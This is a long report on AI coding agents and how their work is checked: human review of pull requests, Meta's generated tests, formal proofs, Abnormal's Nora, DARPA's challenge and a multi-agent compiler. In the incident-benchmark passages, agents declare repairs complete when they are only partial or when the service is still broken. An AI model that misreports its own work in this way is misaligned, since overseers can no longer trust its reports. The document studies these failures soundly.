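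Shared accounts cause a more serious problem when a company relies on approvals as evidence. *Who Approved This?* (2026) examines a financial technology startup where agents acted through people's accounts in a private repository and the review step served as proof of compliance. If an agent can act under an engineer's name, an approval under that name is weak evidence that the engineer gave it.

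Some projects reject many of the pull requests that agents open. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) compared 1,059 agent pull requests, nearly all from Devin, with 953 from people in the same five projects. Maintainers merged 41 per cent of the agents' pull requests and 80 per cent of the people's. Someone other than the author approved 35 per cent of the agents' and 53 per cent of the people's, and about 95 per cent of the approved pull requests in each group were merged. Without an approval, 61 per cent of the people's pull requests were still merged, usually by their authors, compared with 12 per cent of the agents'.

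The name on a pull request may also influence reviewers. In crewAI, one of the five projects, a change that deleted code was accepted under a human author, while the same change stalled at approval under a bot account. This single case can't show how often this happens.

Experience somewhat affects how developers check agents' pull requests. Cynthia and colleagues studied 9,427 agent pull requests from before August 2025. They classed 390 of the 1,701 developers involved as core, roughly the fifth who had written or reviewed the largest share of their project's pull requests, and the other 1,311 as peripheral. Core developers discussed agents' work slightly more and were more consistent in waiting for the automatic checks to pass. Peripheral developers were more likely to merge without running any checks. The sample excludes anyone who had opened no pull request before 2025, so it misses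 newcomers who learned to program with agents and who may check least.

On average, developers in both groups accepted 74.1 per cent of the agents' pull requests without modifying them. Only 1,501 of the 6,819 merged pull requests had any review comments, even counting those from bots. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found more revision in a smaller set of 567 pull requests made with Claude Code. Projects merged 83.8 per cent of them, about 45 per cent of those after further changes. Revision suggests that somebody found something to improve, but code merged unchanged may mean either that the reviewer found no faults or that they didn't look for any.

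### Approval after a glance

In Sentry's *We have a Slopware Factory*, an employee of the error-tracking company describes the approval of a pull request opened by Junior, an agent that staff instruct through Slack. Junior's name is on more of the company's commits than any other contributor's. The employee had asked Junior to remove an experimental task board, without saying which repository it was in or what it included. Junior searched earlier conversations, worked out what the request meant, deleted the code and opened the pull request.

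The employee glanced at the changes, which seemed to match the description, and judged the risk low. They clicked Approve, which met Sentry's minimum requirement that either they or a colleague review the changes, and set the pull request to merge automatically. They expected the automatic checks to catch most bugs, and joked that the agent would never have deleted tests. If a check had failed, Junior would have decided whether to deal with it. The job cost $1.32 and took five minutes of the employee's time.

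A glance was probably enough for this change. The most likely fault was a leftover reference to the deleted board, which someone could remove later. Under Amplifying's rule, the pull request would count as human-reviewed because the reviewer was neither the author nor a bot. Raida and Hou would classify it as having one reviewer who added no code. An equally quick approval of the billing repair would count the same way, although a mistake there could do much more harm.

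One employee's story can't show how common this is, but other research suggests that attention fades. Agarwal and colleagues cite a study by Yu and colleagues in which individual reviewers of agents' work approved more and commented less over time. This is compatible with the Agarwal group's own finding that more agent pull requests were getting human review, because a project can add reviewers while each reads less.

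Mersch and colleagues describe a process with more human review at Vaadin, a Finnish software company. Developers generated code with Claude Code, reviewed and revised it themselves, and then passed it to the repository's owners for a second review. By March 2026, 14 developers had contributed to 230 AI-assisted pull requests in three repositories, and the company had merged 219. The high acceptance rate may mean that the developers caught most problems before the owners saw them, or that the owners rarely refused anything. The case study has no separate measure of quality that would settle this.

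### What a careful reviewer catches

The Sentry employee relied on automatic checks to find what a glance would miss. METR's study of maintainers is the best evidence on how far such checks can be trusted. The maintainers, who came from three established Python projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest), would not have merged about half of the agent changes that passed a benchmark's tests. The changes addressed 95 real issues. These were small jobs, with original human solutions that changed about 17 lines on average, not much more than the billing repair.

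After adjusting for the maintainers' inconsistency, METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points lower than the agents' test pass rate. A company might tolerate some of the changes that maintainers rejected for style, but a test suite fails at its main purpose when it passes code that breaks something else or leaves the problem unsolved.

The tests rarely rejected valid solutions. METR also gave the maintainers a small set of changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where this had happened. Test results on this benchmark were therefore a good reason to reject a failing change but a much weaker reason to accept a passing one.

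METR made the study easier for the agents by telling maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally have demanded. But the agents could not respond to comments, and METR expects that feedback or better instructions would have fixed many of the faults. On GitHub an agent can respond, so a rejection there may only be a request for another version. The pass rate hardly rose between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but the failures became milder, as many attempts that would have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved on code quality.

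The maintainers also knew their projects well and had reason to read closely, since METR paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated the reviews highly. Even so, they were inconsistent about human-written changes too, so a single expert's verdict is far from certain. The study gives a fair idea of what an attentive maintainer can find in code that has passed its tests. A reviewer who spends five minutes on a pull request, and less than half of that time reading it, will presumably find less.

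## Meta and Anthropic: tests and proofs written by AI

Reviewers such as the Sentry employee rely on automatic checks. Most of these are tests, and programmers used to write nearly all of them by hand. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, started giving this work to AI in 2023 and has since described three systems for it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had written mathematical proofs about the code of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use.

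### Adding tests to code that already works

Meta's TestGen-LLM added tests to those engineers had written for the Android versions of Facebook and Instagram. It gave a language model an existing test file, usually with the code under test, and asked for more tests to cover what the engineers had missed. *Automated Unit Test Improvement using Large Language Models at Meta* (Alshahwan, Chheda and colleagues, 2024) describes three filters for each new test. The test had to build, meaning that the computer could turn it into a working program. It had to pass five times in a row, because an unreliable test blocks good changes at random, as Anderson's drag-and-drop test did. It also had to increase coverage, the amount of code that the tests run.

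In late 2023 the tool made 32,531 attempts to generate a test, and only 1,321 of them, about 4 per cent, passed all three filters. Because it could try repeatedly on the same file, it still improved about a tenth of the 1,979 test files to which Meta applied it.

Engineers reviewed the surviving tests at three events where teams had set aside time for testing, and accepted 196 of the 339 proposed, or 58 per cent. Alshahwan and colleagues report a rate of 73 per cent, which appears to exclude the tests that nobody reviewed. At the largest event, Facebook engineers received the tests with no introduction to the tool. They accepted 144 of 280 and left 61 unreviewed.

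Coverage turned out to be a crude measure of a test's value. At the first event, the tool's 17 tests covered 1,460 more lines of code, but a single test accounted for 1,326 of them and six added one line each. An engineer rejected one of the 17 because it ran some code without checking the result, though the model had left a note to add the check later. That test had passed all three filters because a test covers a line just by running it.

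Because TestGen-LLM required every test to pass, it also could not report faults already in the code. If it had been used on the billing program before the repair, when the program still read 03/04/2026 as 4 March for British customers, it would have discarded a test that correctly expected 3 April and might have recommended one that expected 4 March to an engineer. Meta's researchers accepted this limitation because a failing test more often contains a mistake of its own than reveals a bug, and the tool could not tell which was the case.

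TestGen-LLM's tests protect existing behaviour. They pass when the tool writes them and are useful if a later change makes them fail. Meta calls these hardening tests. It uses the term "catching tests" for tests that are meant to fail on a new change and so expose a fault before the change merges.

### Planting faults to check the tests

Mutation testing checks whether a test can detect a mistake. Suppose the repaired billing program reads the day first if the customer is British. A tool copies the program and puts a small fault in the copy, called a mutant, so that it reads the month first. A test that uses the date 05/05/2026 passes on both versions, so it can't detect the fault. A test that uses 03/04/2026 passes on the repaired program and fails on the mutant, so the tool keeps it.

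Older mutation tools plant faults mechanically, such as by replacing a plus sign with a minus, and produce many mutants that resemble no mistake a programmer would make. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes ACH, a tool that plants fewer faults and directs them at a particular concern, which in this study was privacy. A language model wrote faults that might, for example, show a user's data to the wrong person. ACH then generated tests that passed on the real code and failed on the mutant.

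Meta applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) in its Android apps. The system produced 9,095 mutants and 571 tests. Engineers working on Messenger and WhatsApp accepted 73 per cent of the tests they reviewed but considered only 36 per cent relevant to privacy. They evidently found many of the others useful for different reasons, so the acceptance rate greatly overstates how precisely ACH targeted privacy.

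Some planted faults make no difference to what a program does. If the billing program counts lateness in whole days, "more than 30 days late" and "at least 31 days late" mean the same thing, and no test can distinguish the two versions. ACH used a language model to identify these equivalent mutants. Of the mutants the model labelled equivalent, 79 per cent were, but it found only 47 per cent of all the equivalent mutants. Simple preprocessing of the code raised these figures to 95 and 96 per cent.

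Each of the 571 tests had detected a planted fault, which is better evidence of its value than coverage. None had exposed a real fault in the existing code, because each had to pass when run on that code. Like TestGen-LLM, ACH does not check whether the existing code does what it should. On the unrepaired billing program, it would treat 4 March as correct, plant a fault that produced some other date, and keep a test that required 4 March.

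### Testing one change at a time

Meta's third system writes catching tests. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (2026) describes how the system generates tests when an engineer submits a change and looks for any that pass on the old version of the program and fail on the new one. Such a failure means the change has altered the program's behaviour, which may be what the engineer intended. The billing repair should fail a test that expects 4 March for a British customer. If it also fails a test that expects 4 March for an American customer, the repair is faulty.

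Meta analysed 22,126 generated tests. Methods that took account of the code change produced about four times as many suspicious failures as hardening tests did. Fixed rules and AI judges then screened the failures, reducing the number that people had to examine by 70 per cent. The researchers took 41 of these failures to the engineers responsible, who confirmed that eight were real faults. Four of the eight would have caused serious failures.

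About four in five of the reported failures were therefore not confirmed faults. This rate may be acceptable, because engineers can often quickly answer a question about a change they have just written, and a serious failure at Meta can affect a great many people. The eight confirmed faults don't show how many others the system missed.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the screening worked. One automatic score marked 23.4 per cent of cases as likely faults when engineers had abandoned the change, compared with 6.7 per cent when they had accepted it. However, engineers abandon changes for many reasons, and each group had fewer than 80 cases.

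At Meta, engineers still decided what the program should do. They accepted or rejected tests from TestGen-LLM and ACH that would constrain later changes, and with catching tests they judged whether a change in behaviour was intentional. A catching test does not have to be added to the permanent test suite, so engineers can make that judgement without taking on another test to maintain.

### Proofs for 123 libraries

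Even 22,126 tests check only a finite number of cases. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property for every input in a stated range. It used to be extremely laborious. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel (the core program that controls a computer's resources). The seL4 project reports no case of its verified code violating its specification since the main proof was finished in 2009.

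Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's researchers and the verification firm Theorem used Claude to do similar work on ordinary libraries. They started from fuzz tests, which check whether a program crashes on huge numbers of generated inputs. The libraries already had these tests through OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that runs them on open-source software.

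Claude turned the fuzz tests into mathematical specifications, according to РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Russian-language news report. A typical specification stated that the program would exit normally on every permitted input. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that this rules out crashes, memory errors such as writing outside the space allotted to the program, and failures of assertions, the checks that programmers build into their code. The proofs covered 239 entry points, the places where fuzz tests feed data into a library, and inputs of up to 64 MB.

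Claude wrote about 180 million lines of proof, and a typical proof was about 600,000 lines long. Nobody could have read them all, but a program called Rocq checked them. A proof checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions and the rules of logic. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this makes writing proofs an excellent job for language models. If a model writes a false step, the checker rejects it and the model must try again.

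The checker is also software and may have bugs. Most designs limit the risk by leaving the final check to a small part of the program, the kernel, which people can examine closely. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that, as a further precaution, programmers have written the kernel of Lean, another proof checker, in several languages, since a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

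A checked proof therefore gives very strong assurance that the program, as the researchers modelled it, meets its specification, but it can't establish that the specification describes the right behaviour. People had made the important choices here. The researchers chose the general property, that programs should not crash, and the existing fuzz tests determined where it applied. Claude translated those choices into mathematics and found the proofs. Each specification also stayed fixed while Claude worked on its proof, whereas some research systems change their evaluators during a search.

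When a bug made a library violate its specification, no valid proof was possible. Claude fixed some of these bugs and then proved that the repaired code met the specification. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with an input of about 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory, so ordinary fuzz tests were unlikely to find it. Another was in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML.

Claude could find faults in existing code without working out what each library was for, because hardly anyone wants a program to crash, whatever it does. The proofs don't depend on a program's purpose either, so they leave a great deal unchecked. The unrepaired billing program, for example, read British dates in the wrong order without crashing, so it could have passed the same kind of proof unless somebody had written an assertion about dates.

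The proofs also apply only to single-threaded programs, which carry out one sequence of instructions at a time, and to a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V processors. Because they are about the compiled machine code, a mistake by the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine instructions, can't invalidate the proofs. But most laptops and phones use other processors, so their copies of the same libraries consist of different instructions, which the proofs don't cover.

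Faults can also lie just outside what a proof covers. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes an experiment in which Claude helped test a program verified in Lean. In 105 million runs, the program's own code had no memory errors, but the experiment found two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run.

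### When the code is the only guide

A common objection to AI-written tests is that a model that learns what the code should do by reading it will repeat the code's mistakes. The old billing program, for example, may contain nothing to suggest that 4 March is wrong. A good model might guess it from the word "Britain", but only by using knowledge from outside the program.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) measured how well models make such guesses. The researchers collected 21 logic bugs from four open-source projects, nine of them from the database program SQLite. Logic bugs break a rule the software should follow, often without causing a crash. Claude Mythos 5 received the faulty code but not the later repair. It had three attempts at each bug to supply an input on which the faulty and repaired versions gave different results.

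Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Claude, given only the code, found 11 of the 21 bugs by reviewing it as an agent and eight by trying to write an informal argument that the code was correct. When the researchers also supplied the rule the code was meant to follow, the totals rose to 20 and 21, respectively.

| Method | Bugs found from code alone | Bugs found when told the rule |
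|---|---|---|
| Code review by an agent | 11 | 20 |
| Informal proof of correctness | 8 | 21 |
| Fuzzing with help from the model | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution (reasoning about many inputs at once) | 0 | 2 confirmed by the tool |

The objection is therefore only partly right, because a capable model can infer many rules even when the code breaks them. Stating the rules also probably helps less than the table suggests. The researchers told Claude exactly which rule the bug violated, which must have helped it decide where to look. A company with 200 written requirements doesn't know in advance which one its program breaks.

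Newer models found more of the 21 bugs. In the same code review without the rules, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Some of the improvement may come from memory, since Claude Opus 5 and later models could recall at least eight of the ten bugs made public by the end of 2024. Of the nine bugs unknown to every model the researchers questioned, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five, so memory doesn't explain all the improvement.

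One remedy is to look for general rules that don't depend on the details of the code. In *Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues built an agent that proposes properties code should have, then tries many inputs to find one that violates them. For the billing program, it might propose that no customer should pay a late fee before the date they agreed to pay. The agent found bugs in NumPy, SciPy and Pandas, three widely used Python packages for working with data. The researchers checked its findings extensively by hand before reporting them, so people still decided whether a violation was a bug.

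People can also write or review the specification separately from the code. Google DeepMind did this in a project, published in November 2026, to verify the encryption code of the messaging app Signal. ETV Bharat (2026, in Punjabi) reports that researchers and AI models turned Signal's security goals into formal specifications, and human experts reviewed every one. Agents then wrote more than six million lines of proof, and the whole verification took four weeks. According to Tom's Hardware (*Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*), the agents flagged about 1 per cent of the code base for people to check.

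The Signal team also tested the specifications by putting two real bugs that Signal had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system proved that the faulty version was insecure. This is mutation testing applied to a specification, since if the specification had been too weak to rule out the bugs, the faulty code would have passed. Two bugs are a small sample, but the method could easily be extended to more.

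StrongDM tries to keep its tests independent by hiding the test scenarios from the agents that write its code, but someone still has to choose good scenarios.

Having AI write the specification as well would remove more human work, but a model could write a specification that is too weak and then prove that the code meets it, and the checker would correctly accept the proof. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn in a report by Inc. Russia that automating specifications can give developers a false sense of security. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, points out that human designers can't anticipate everything either, because people use software in unexpected ways.

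For this reason, proofs haven't made testing unnecessary. Will Wilson, who heads the testing company Antithesis, told Inc. Russia that his company had spent millions of dollars on formal verification and that its own tests had then found more flaws in the verified code. Wilson has a commercial interest in this claim, but the two bugs outside the Lean proofs support it.

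## Abnormal and DARPA: diagnosing and repairing faults

A failed test or a customer complaint can show that a program has a fault, but someone still has to find the cause. This diagnosis can take an engineer longer than the repair. Abnormal AI, a security software company, has given much of its diagnosis to Nora, a system that investigates customers' bug reports and proposes fixes. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest in which AI systems had to find and repair planted security flaws without human help.

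### One ticket at Abnormal

In September 2026, one of Abnormal's customers kept getting empty results when searching a security dashboard. A support engineer filed a ticket, and about seven hours later the fix was in use. Abnormal gives the following times.

| Time | What happened | Human decision |
|---|---|---|
| 08:48 | A support engineer filed the ticket | The problem is worth reporting |
| 09:02 | Nora posted a diagnosis and three possible fixes | None |
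| 12:29 | Nora attached a plan and opened a draft pull request | None recorded |
| By 12:38 | A coding agent wrote the change and seven tests | None |
| 12:38 | The on-call engineer marked the pull request ready | The change deserves review |
| 12:40 | The same engineer approved it | The change is acceptable |
| 13:34 | A second engineer approved it, and it merged a minute later | The change is acceptable |
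| 16:06 | The on-call engineer closed the ticket after the regular release | The problem is solved |

When Nora researches a ticket, it reads the comments and any related tickets while several agents search a copy of the company's code. It also reads transcripts of customer calls, which often describe a problem more clearly than the ticket does. Each diagnosis relies partly on 88 short files that employees wrote about where important code is, which product decisions are settled and whom to ask.

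For the dashboard, Nora recommended the smallest of its three fixes, which extended existing code to pass on three search settings instead of one. The plan listed the two files to change, the command to run the tests, the team that should review the work, and what the change would not touch. The coding agent finished in under eight minutes, and nobody edited its code.

Abnormal says a person only decided whether to merge, but the timeline shows more human involvement than that. Abnormal also says a person approves each plan before any code is written, yet the timeline doesn't record an approval. Someone may have given it in the three and a half hours after the diagnosis, but if they waited for Nora to post the plan, they had only a minute or two. The timing matters because the plan commits the agent to a diagnosis, and an engineer who reviews the finished code may check only that it follows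 the plan.

At Abnormal, a person must approve every production change before it merges. This places its people in the loop by the definitions in Chen and colleagues' survey, although Abnormal describes them as "above the loop".

### Why the totals give no success rate

Nora has researched more than 18,000 tickets. From late April to October 2026, engineers merged more than 360 of its pull requests, with the monthly number rising from 14 in May to 100 in September. The ratio of merged pull requests to tickets, 2 per cent, does not measure Nora's success rate because many tickets needed no code change. One team found that 80 to 90 per cent of its tickets needed only an explanation to the customer, so it uses Nora only for research.

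The merge rate is better calculated from the tickets that led to a pull request, about 1,168 by Abnormal's count. On that basis it is roughly 30 per cent, although some pull requests may still be open. Even this rate depends partly on whether anyone had time to look. Most pull requests opened by an automatic rule never got a human review, and a person had looked at hardly any of those that the company closed without merging. From June to September, among pull requests that a person had asked for, engineers merged 55 per cent of those for which GitHub listed someone as responsible and 28 per cent of the rest. Naming an engineer can't improve the diagnosis, though people may be more willing to put their names to promising work.

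Merge rates also depended on where the tickets came from. The four strongest projects, all run by internal engineering teams, merged between 61 and 82 per cent of their pull requests. The project for customer issues merged 18.6 per cent, mainly because a product manager had to review and refine the requirements first. A better diagnosis of the code would not have clarified those requirements.

None of these figures measures how often Nora identified the right cause. Engineers could measure this by comparing a random sample of its diagnoses with what eventually solved each problem. Abnormal reports that 0.4 per cent of research tickets have failed permanently since July, but a run can finish normally and still reach the wrong conclusion.

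### Handing a ticket back

Any stage of Abnormal's process can have an off-ramp, the company's term for returning work to a person. If the research or plan was wrong, the ticket goes back to that stage. If only the code was wrong, the agent revises the same pull request. When a run breaks down, the system retries once, then labels the ticket and notifies whoever requested the work.

People then try to fix the cause of the failure, which Abnormal says is almost always missing context rather than a weak model. For example, a team might add a product decision to its files and rerun Nora's research on the old ticket. The rerun hides Nora's earlier comments, so the agent has to reach the answer from the new information.

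The company's first pilot shows why this was necessary. In one week the system opened 19 pull requests for 13 of a team's 16 tickets, and none fixed its ticket at the first attempt. At least six of the 16 tickets needed no code change, so the agent must have written code for at least three of those. Nora now has to state first whether a code change is required. Abnormal blames the agent for only one of the four weaknesses the pilot exposed, its lack of a map of the code. The others were organisational, such as product decisions that existed only in people's heads.

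Shrivu's *Designing Software for Software Factories* uses "software factory" to mean an AI system and its surrounding organisation that together take customer requests through to release. It recommends counting off-ramps at every stage. Abnormal has not published this count, which would be more informative than the number of merges. For Shrivu, a system that needs a product manager to scope every ticket does not count as a software factory, and Abnormal's customer-issue project would have difficulty meeting that standard.

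### A contest with the problem settled in advance

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, held from 2023 to 2025, needed no product manager because the organisers defined the faults beforehand. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports that the seven systems ran for about 143 hours while their makers had no access to them. Each system had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of credit for AI models. The organisers planted flaws modelled on past ones in real open-source projects, such as the network analyser Wireshark. They also supplied fuzz tests as entry points to the code.

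A system could earn up to two points for proving that it had found a flaw, by submitting an input that made the program crash or otherwise misbehave, and up to six for a patch that removed the flaw without breaking the program. Correctly judging whether a reported flaw was genuine earned up to one point. A system could also gain up to seven points by linking its findings about the same flaw, or lose up to seven by linking them wrongly. Points fell by as much as half over time, and inaccurate submissions reduced the total.

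The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs from every team. This worked as a kind of held-out test, because a patch that blocked only the input its own system had found could fail on another team's.

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). At the semifinal a year earlier, systems had found 37 per cent and patched 25 per cent. The 68 per cent is a share of all 63 flaws, although one sentence in the announcement describes it as a share of those identified. The systems patched about 80 per cent of the flaws they found.

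These are the combined results of seven systems, and no single system did as well. Much of the lead held by the winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, came from continuing to run. Zhang and colleagues found no activity from the second- and third-placed systems in the later phases, when many of the easier flaws appeared.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Its *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be a proof, a patch, an assessment of a report or a set of linked findings, so $152 was not the cost of a complete repair. The teams spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That overestimates the cost for a single system, because several teams often repaired the same flaw.

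### Repairs that miss the cause

Stopping a crash is easier than removing its cause, and automatic checks may not detect the difference. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, running the early 2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the crash-triggering inputs for the same 63 flaws. Of the 53 patches that passed every automatic check, human reviewers judged 20 to be wrong. The contest systems mostly did better, but only 23 per cent of the fourth-placed team's patches were accurate, compared with about 84 per cent of Team Atlanta's.

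Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) repeated the exercise with ten combinations of newer models and harnesses. The best fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws correctly, up from 33 for the 2025 agent. But when the researchers read all 630 patches, they found that even for the best combinations, about 20 per cent of the patches that passed the automatic checks were wrong. For the weakest, about 40 per cent were wrong.

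Some of the wrong patches reflected a bad diagnosis. For example, when a program miscalculated the length of some data and wrote past the end of its allotted memory, an agent might allot more memory without fixing the calculation. The researchers counted 38 cases where an agent treated only the symptom. In 55 cases, the patch changed the program's intended behavior. Having another agent choose among three candidate patches helped, apparently because a clumsy repair is easier to spot next to a clean one.

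The agents in both experiments started with a reliable record of the crash. Bug reports from people are often less reliable. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) tested models on information that was only partly correct. On average, 26 per cent of the models' patches fixed the flaw without weakening security elsewhere or wrongly changing the application.

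### From planted flaws to real ones

Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that more than six months after the final, all seven contest systems remained largely unusable outside their original teams, because the teams had built them for a cloud environment that DARPA had since shut down. The researchers adapted one of the systems, Atlantis, to run locally and found ten previously unknown bugs in eight projects.

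DARPA also offered the finalists prizes for working on real software. By March 2026 they had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They had to adapt their systems to write reports for people, because the contest had required only data for a scoring program. Woeste, in *Hack to the Future*, reports that the FuzzingBrain team later found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and fixed 36.

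Finding flaws has since outpaced repairing them. Trail of Bits, the runner-up, now works with OpenAI on a separate project to secure open-source software, and lists 2,036 potential bugs in 70 code bases and 466 merged fixes. Some of those fixes broke things that had worked before. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) cites an internal study in which Trail of Bits found 21 such regressions among more than 130 merged changes. None of the regressions broke a security protection.

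### Deciding whether there is a fault

The contest included a small test of whether systems could recognise false alarms. The organisers sent out 13 security alerts, eight genuine and five false. Two systems that asked an AI model to judge every alert got ten and nine right. Systems that relied on producing a crash could confirm genuine alerts but could not reject false ones, because failing to cause a crash doesn't prove that none is possible.

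The organisers already knew the answers for these alerts, but not for the real flaws that the systems found by accident. Published counts of these flaws differ. DARPA announced 18, Zhang and colleagues count 25, and Woeste describes 27 issues that engineers at the security firm Ada Logics reproduced after the contest.

Even reproducing an issue did not settle whether it was a security flaw. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading Microsoft Office files, tell users to expect any type of exception (an error that interrupts normal running) when they process a document. Under the project's rules, an input that causes an exception is therefore not a security flaw. Woeste suggests that systems that look for flaws should check a project's documentation before reporting anything, which would help where maintainers have written down what they expect.

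A company also has to make this kind of judgement about ordinary complaints. The British customer's late fee became evidence of a fault only once somebody had decided that the billing program should follow the local date order. At Abnormal, product managers and engineers make many of these decisions, and they can reject Nora's first answer on each ticket.

The consequences of a mistake differ too. DARPA could safely leave people out because a bad patch only lost a team points. When Abnormal's engineers merge a bad patch, customers may receive it the same afternoon.

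### Incidents in live systems

Diagnosing a failing service is harder while people are using it. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) recreated 20 such incidents in business applications under continuous traffic. It tested ten combinations of model and harness over 3,000 attempts of up to an hour each. A repair counted only if the service recovered, the fix lasted, and the agent had changed nothing outside its permitted scope. The highest success rate was 64.3 per cent, from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

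The researchers graded repairs, not explanations, but the repairs give a good idea of where diagnosis fell short. Twelve of the incidents had more than one fault. In 595 of 1,779 attempts at these, the agent carried out only part of the known solution. Only 15 of those 595 attempts succeeded, but the agent declared the job complete in 549 of them. Many agents had evidently found one cause and stopped looking. Raising the models' reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest more than doubled the cost and lifted the success rate from 39.2 to 43.8 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

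Agents also failed after taking all the right actions, in 672 of 1,638 attempts across the 20 incidents. In about half of these failures, the agent declared success while the service was still outside its normal limits. In most of the others, it failed a safety check, often by making a further change that undid its repair.

An agent can also name the right cause of a fault without confirming it. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on recorded failures in two applications. The best accuracy was 78 per cent on one and 68 per cent on the other. GPT-5, now an old model, gave the correct cause without collecting all the evidence needed to confirm it in 33.1 and 29.4 per cent of cases. An engineer who receives such a diagnosis has to finish the investigation or trust the answer.

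Overlapping incidents are harder still. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, and a set of fixed rules with no AI model came second. The top method correctly located 49 per cent of the faults, but no method repaired more than 2.4 per cent before they expired. The test was deliberately severe, since each fault lasted only four to twelve minutes, and it used cheaper models than the strongest available.

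Nearly all these tests are designed for cases where something is broken. Of the 13 benchmarks that Fu and colleagues compare, including their own, only ORCA-bench fully covers cases where the right response is to change nothing. Scores on the others are therefore poor predictors of how an agent would handle Abnormal's customer tickets, many of which need only an explanation.

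## Anthropic's compiler and OpenAI's product: people build the tests and tools

Abnormal's agents and DARPA's contestants repaired software that people had written. In February 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each described a project in which agents wrote all the code from the beginning. Anthropic's agents built a compiler for C, the main language of the Linux operating system, and OpenAI's agents built an application for the company's staff. The people on both projects spent most of their time on the tests, documents and tools that the agents used.

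### Sixteen agents and a shared folder

In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the compiler in parallel. Carlini started with a short specification for a new compiler that was compatible with GCC, a widely used free compiler, and could compile the Linux kernel. Carlini made a few design decisions and left the rest to the agents.

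No agent managed the others. An agent claimed a task by putting a small text file in a shared folder, with a name such as "parse_if_statement". If two agents claimed the same task, Git, the program that tracks changes to the code, made the second one choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes with its own, sent the result to the shared code base and deleted its file. The changes often conflicted, and the agents resolved the conflicts themselves.

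Each agent then started a new session with no memory of the last one, so Carlini told them to keep notes on their progress. Some agents had ongoing jobs, such as removing duplicate code or criticising the design.

Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of code. Using the model cost just under $20,000, not counting Carlini's time. The compiler could build a working version of Linux for three families of processor. It also compiled the database PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and it passed 99 per cent of the tests in most compiler test suites, including GCC's "torture" suite of more than 900 demanding C programs.

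The compiler still depended on GCC in places. On ordinary PCs, Linux starts with a piece of code that must fit into 32 kilobytes. The agents' compiler turned this code into more than 60 kilobytes, so it called GCC for that step. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were unreliable, and Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration. The compiler failed on some projects, and the programs it did compile were less efficient than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking things that had worked.

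### What the researcher did

Carlini put most of the effort into the agents' environment, reasoning that an agent with a faulty test will solve the wrong problem. Carlini found good test suites, wrote scripts to build open-source programs with the new compiler, and watched for mistakes that called for new tests. Late in the project, the agents began to break old features whenever they added new ones, so Carlini added automatic checks that kept changes that broke working code out of the code base.

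The test output also had to suit a model rather than a person. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so useless output crowds out useful information. Carlini's tests printed a few lines and put the details in a file. Each error went on one line with the word "ERROR" and the reason, so a simple search would find both.

The agents also judged time poorly and would run tests for hours. Carlini added a fast option that ran only 1 or 10 per cent of the tests. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell when it had broken something, but the samples differed between agents and together covered every file.

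While hundreds of separate tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge task, so all 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote one another's work.

Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. A new test compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest, chosen at random, with the agents' compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the agents' compiler had handled its files correctly. If it failed, the test could switch some of those files back to GCC and try again to narrow down the fault. This let each agent work on a different bug in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding them took another round of elimination.

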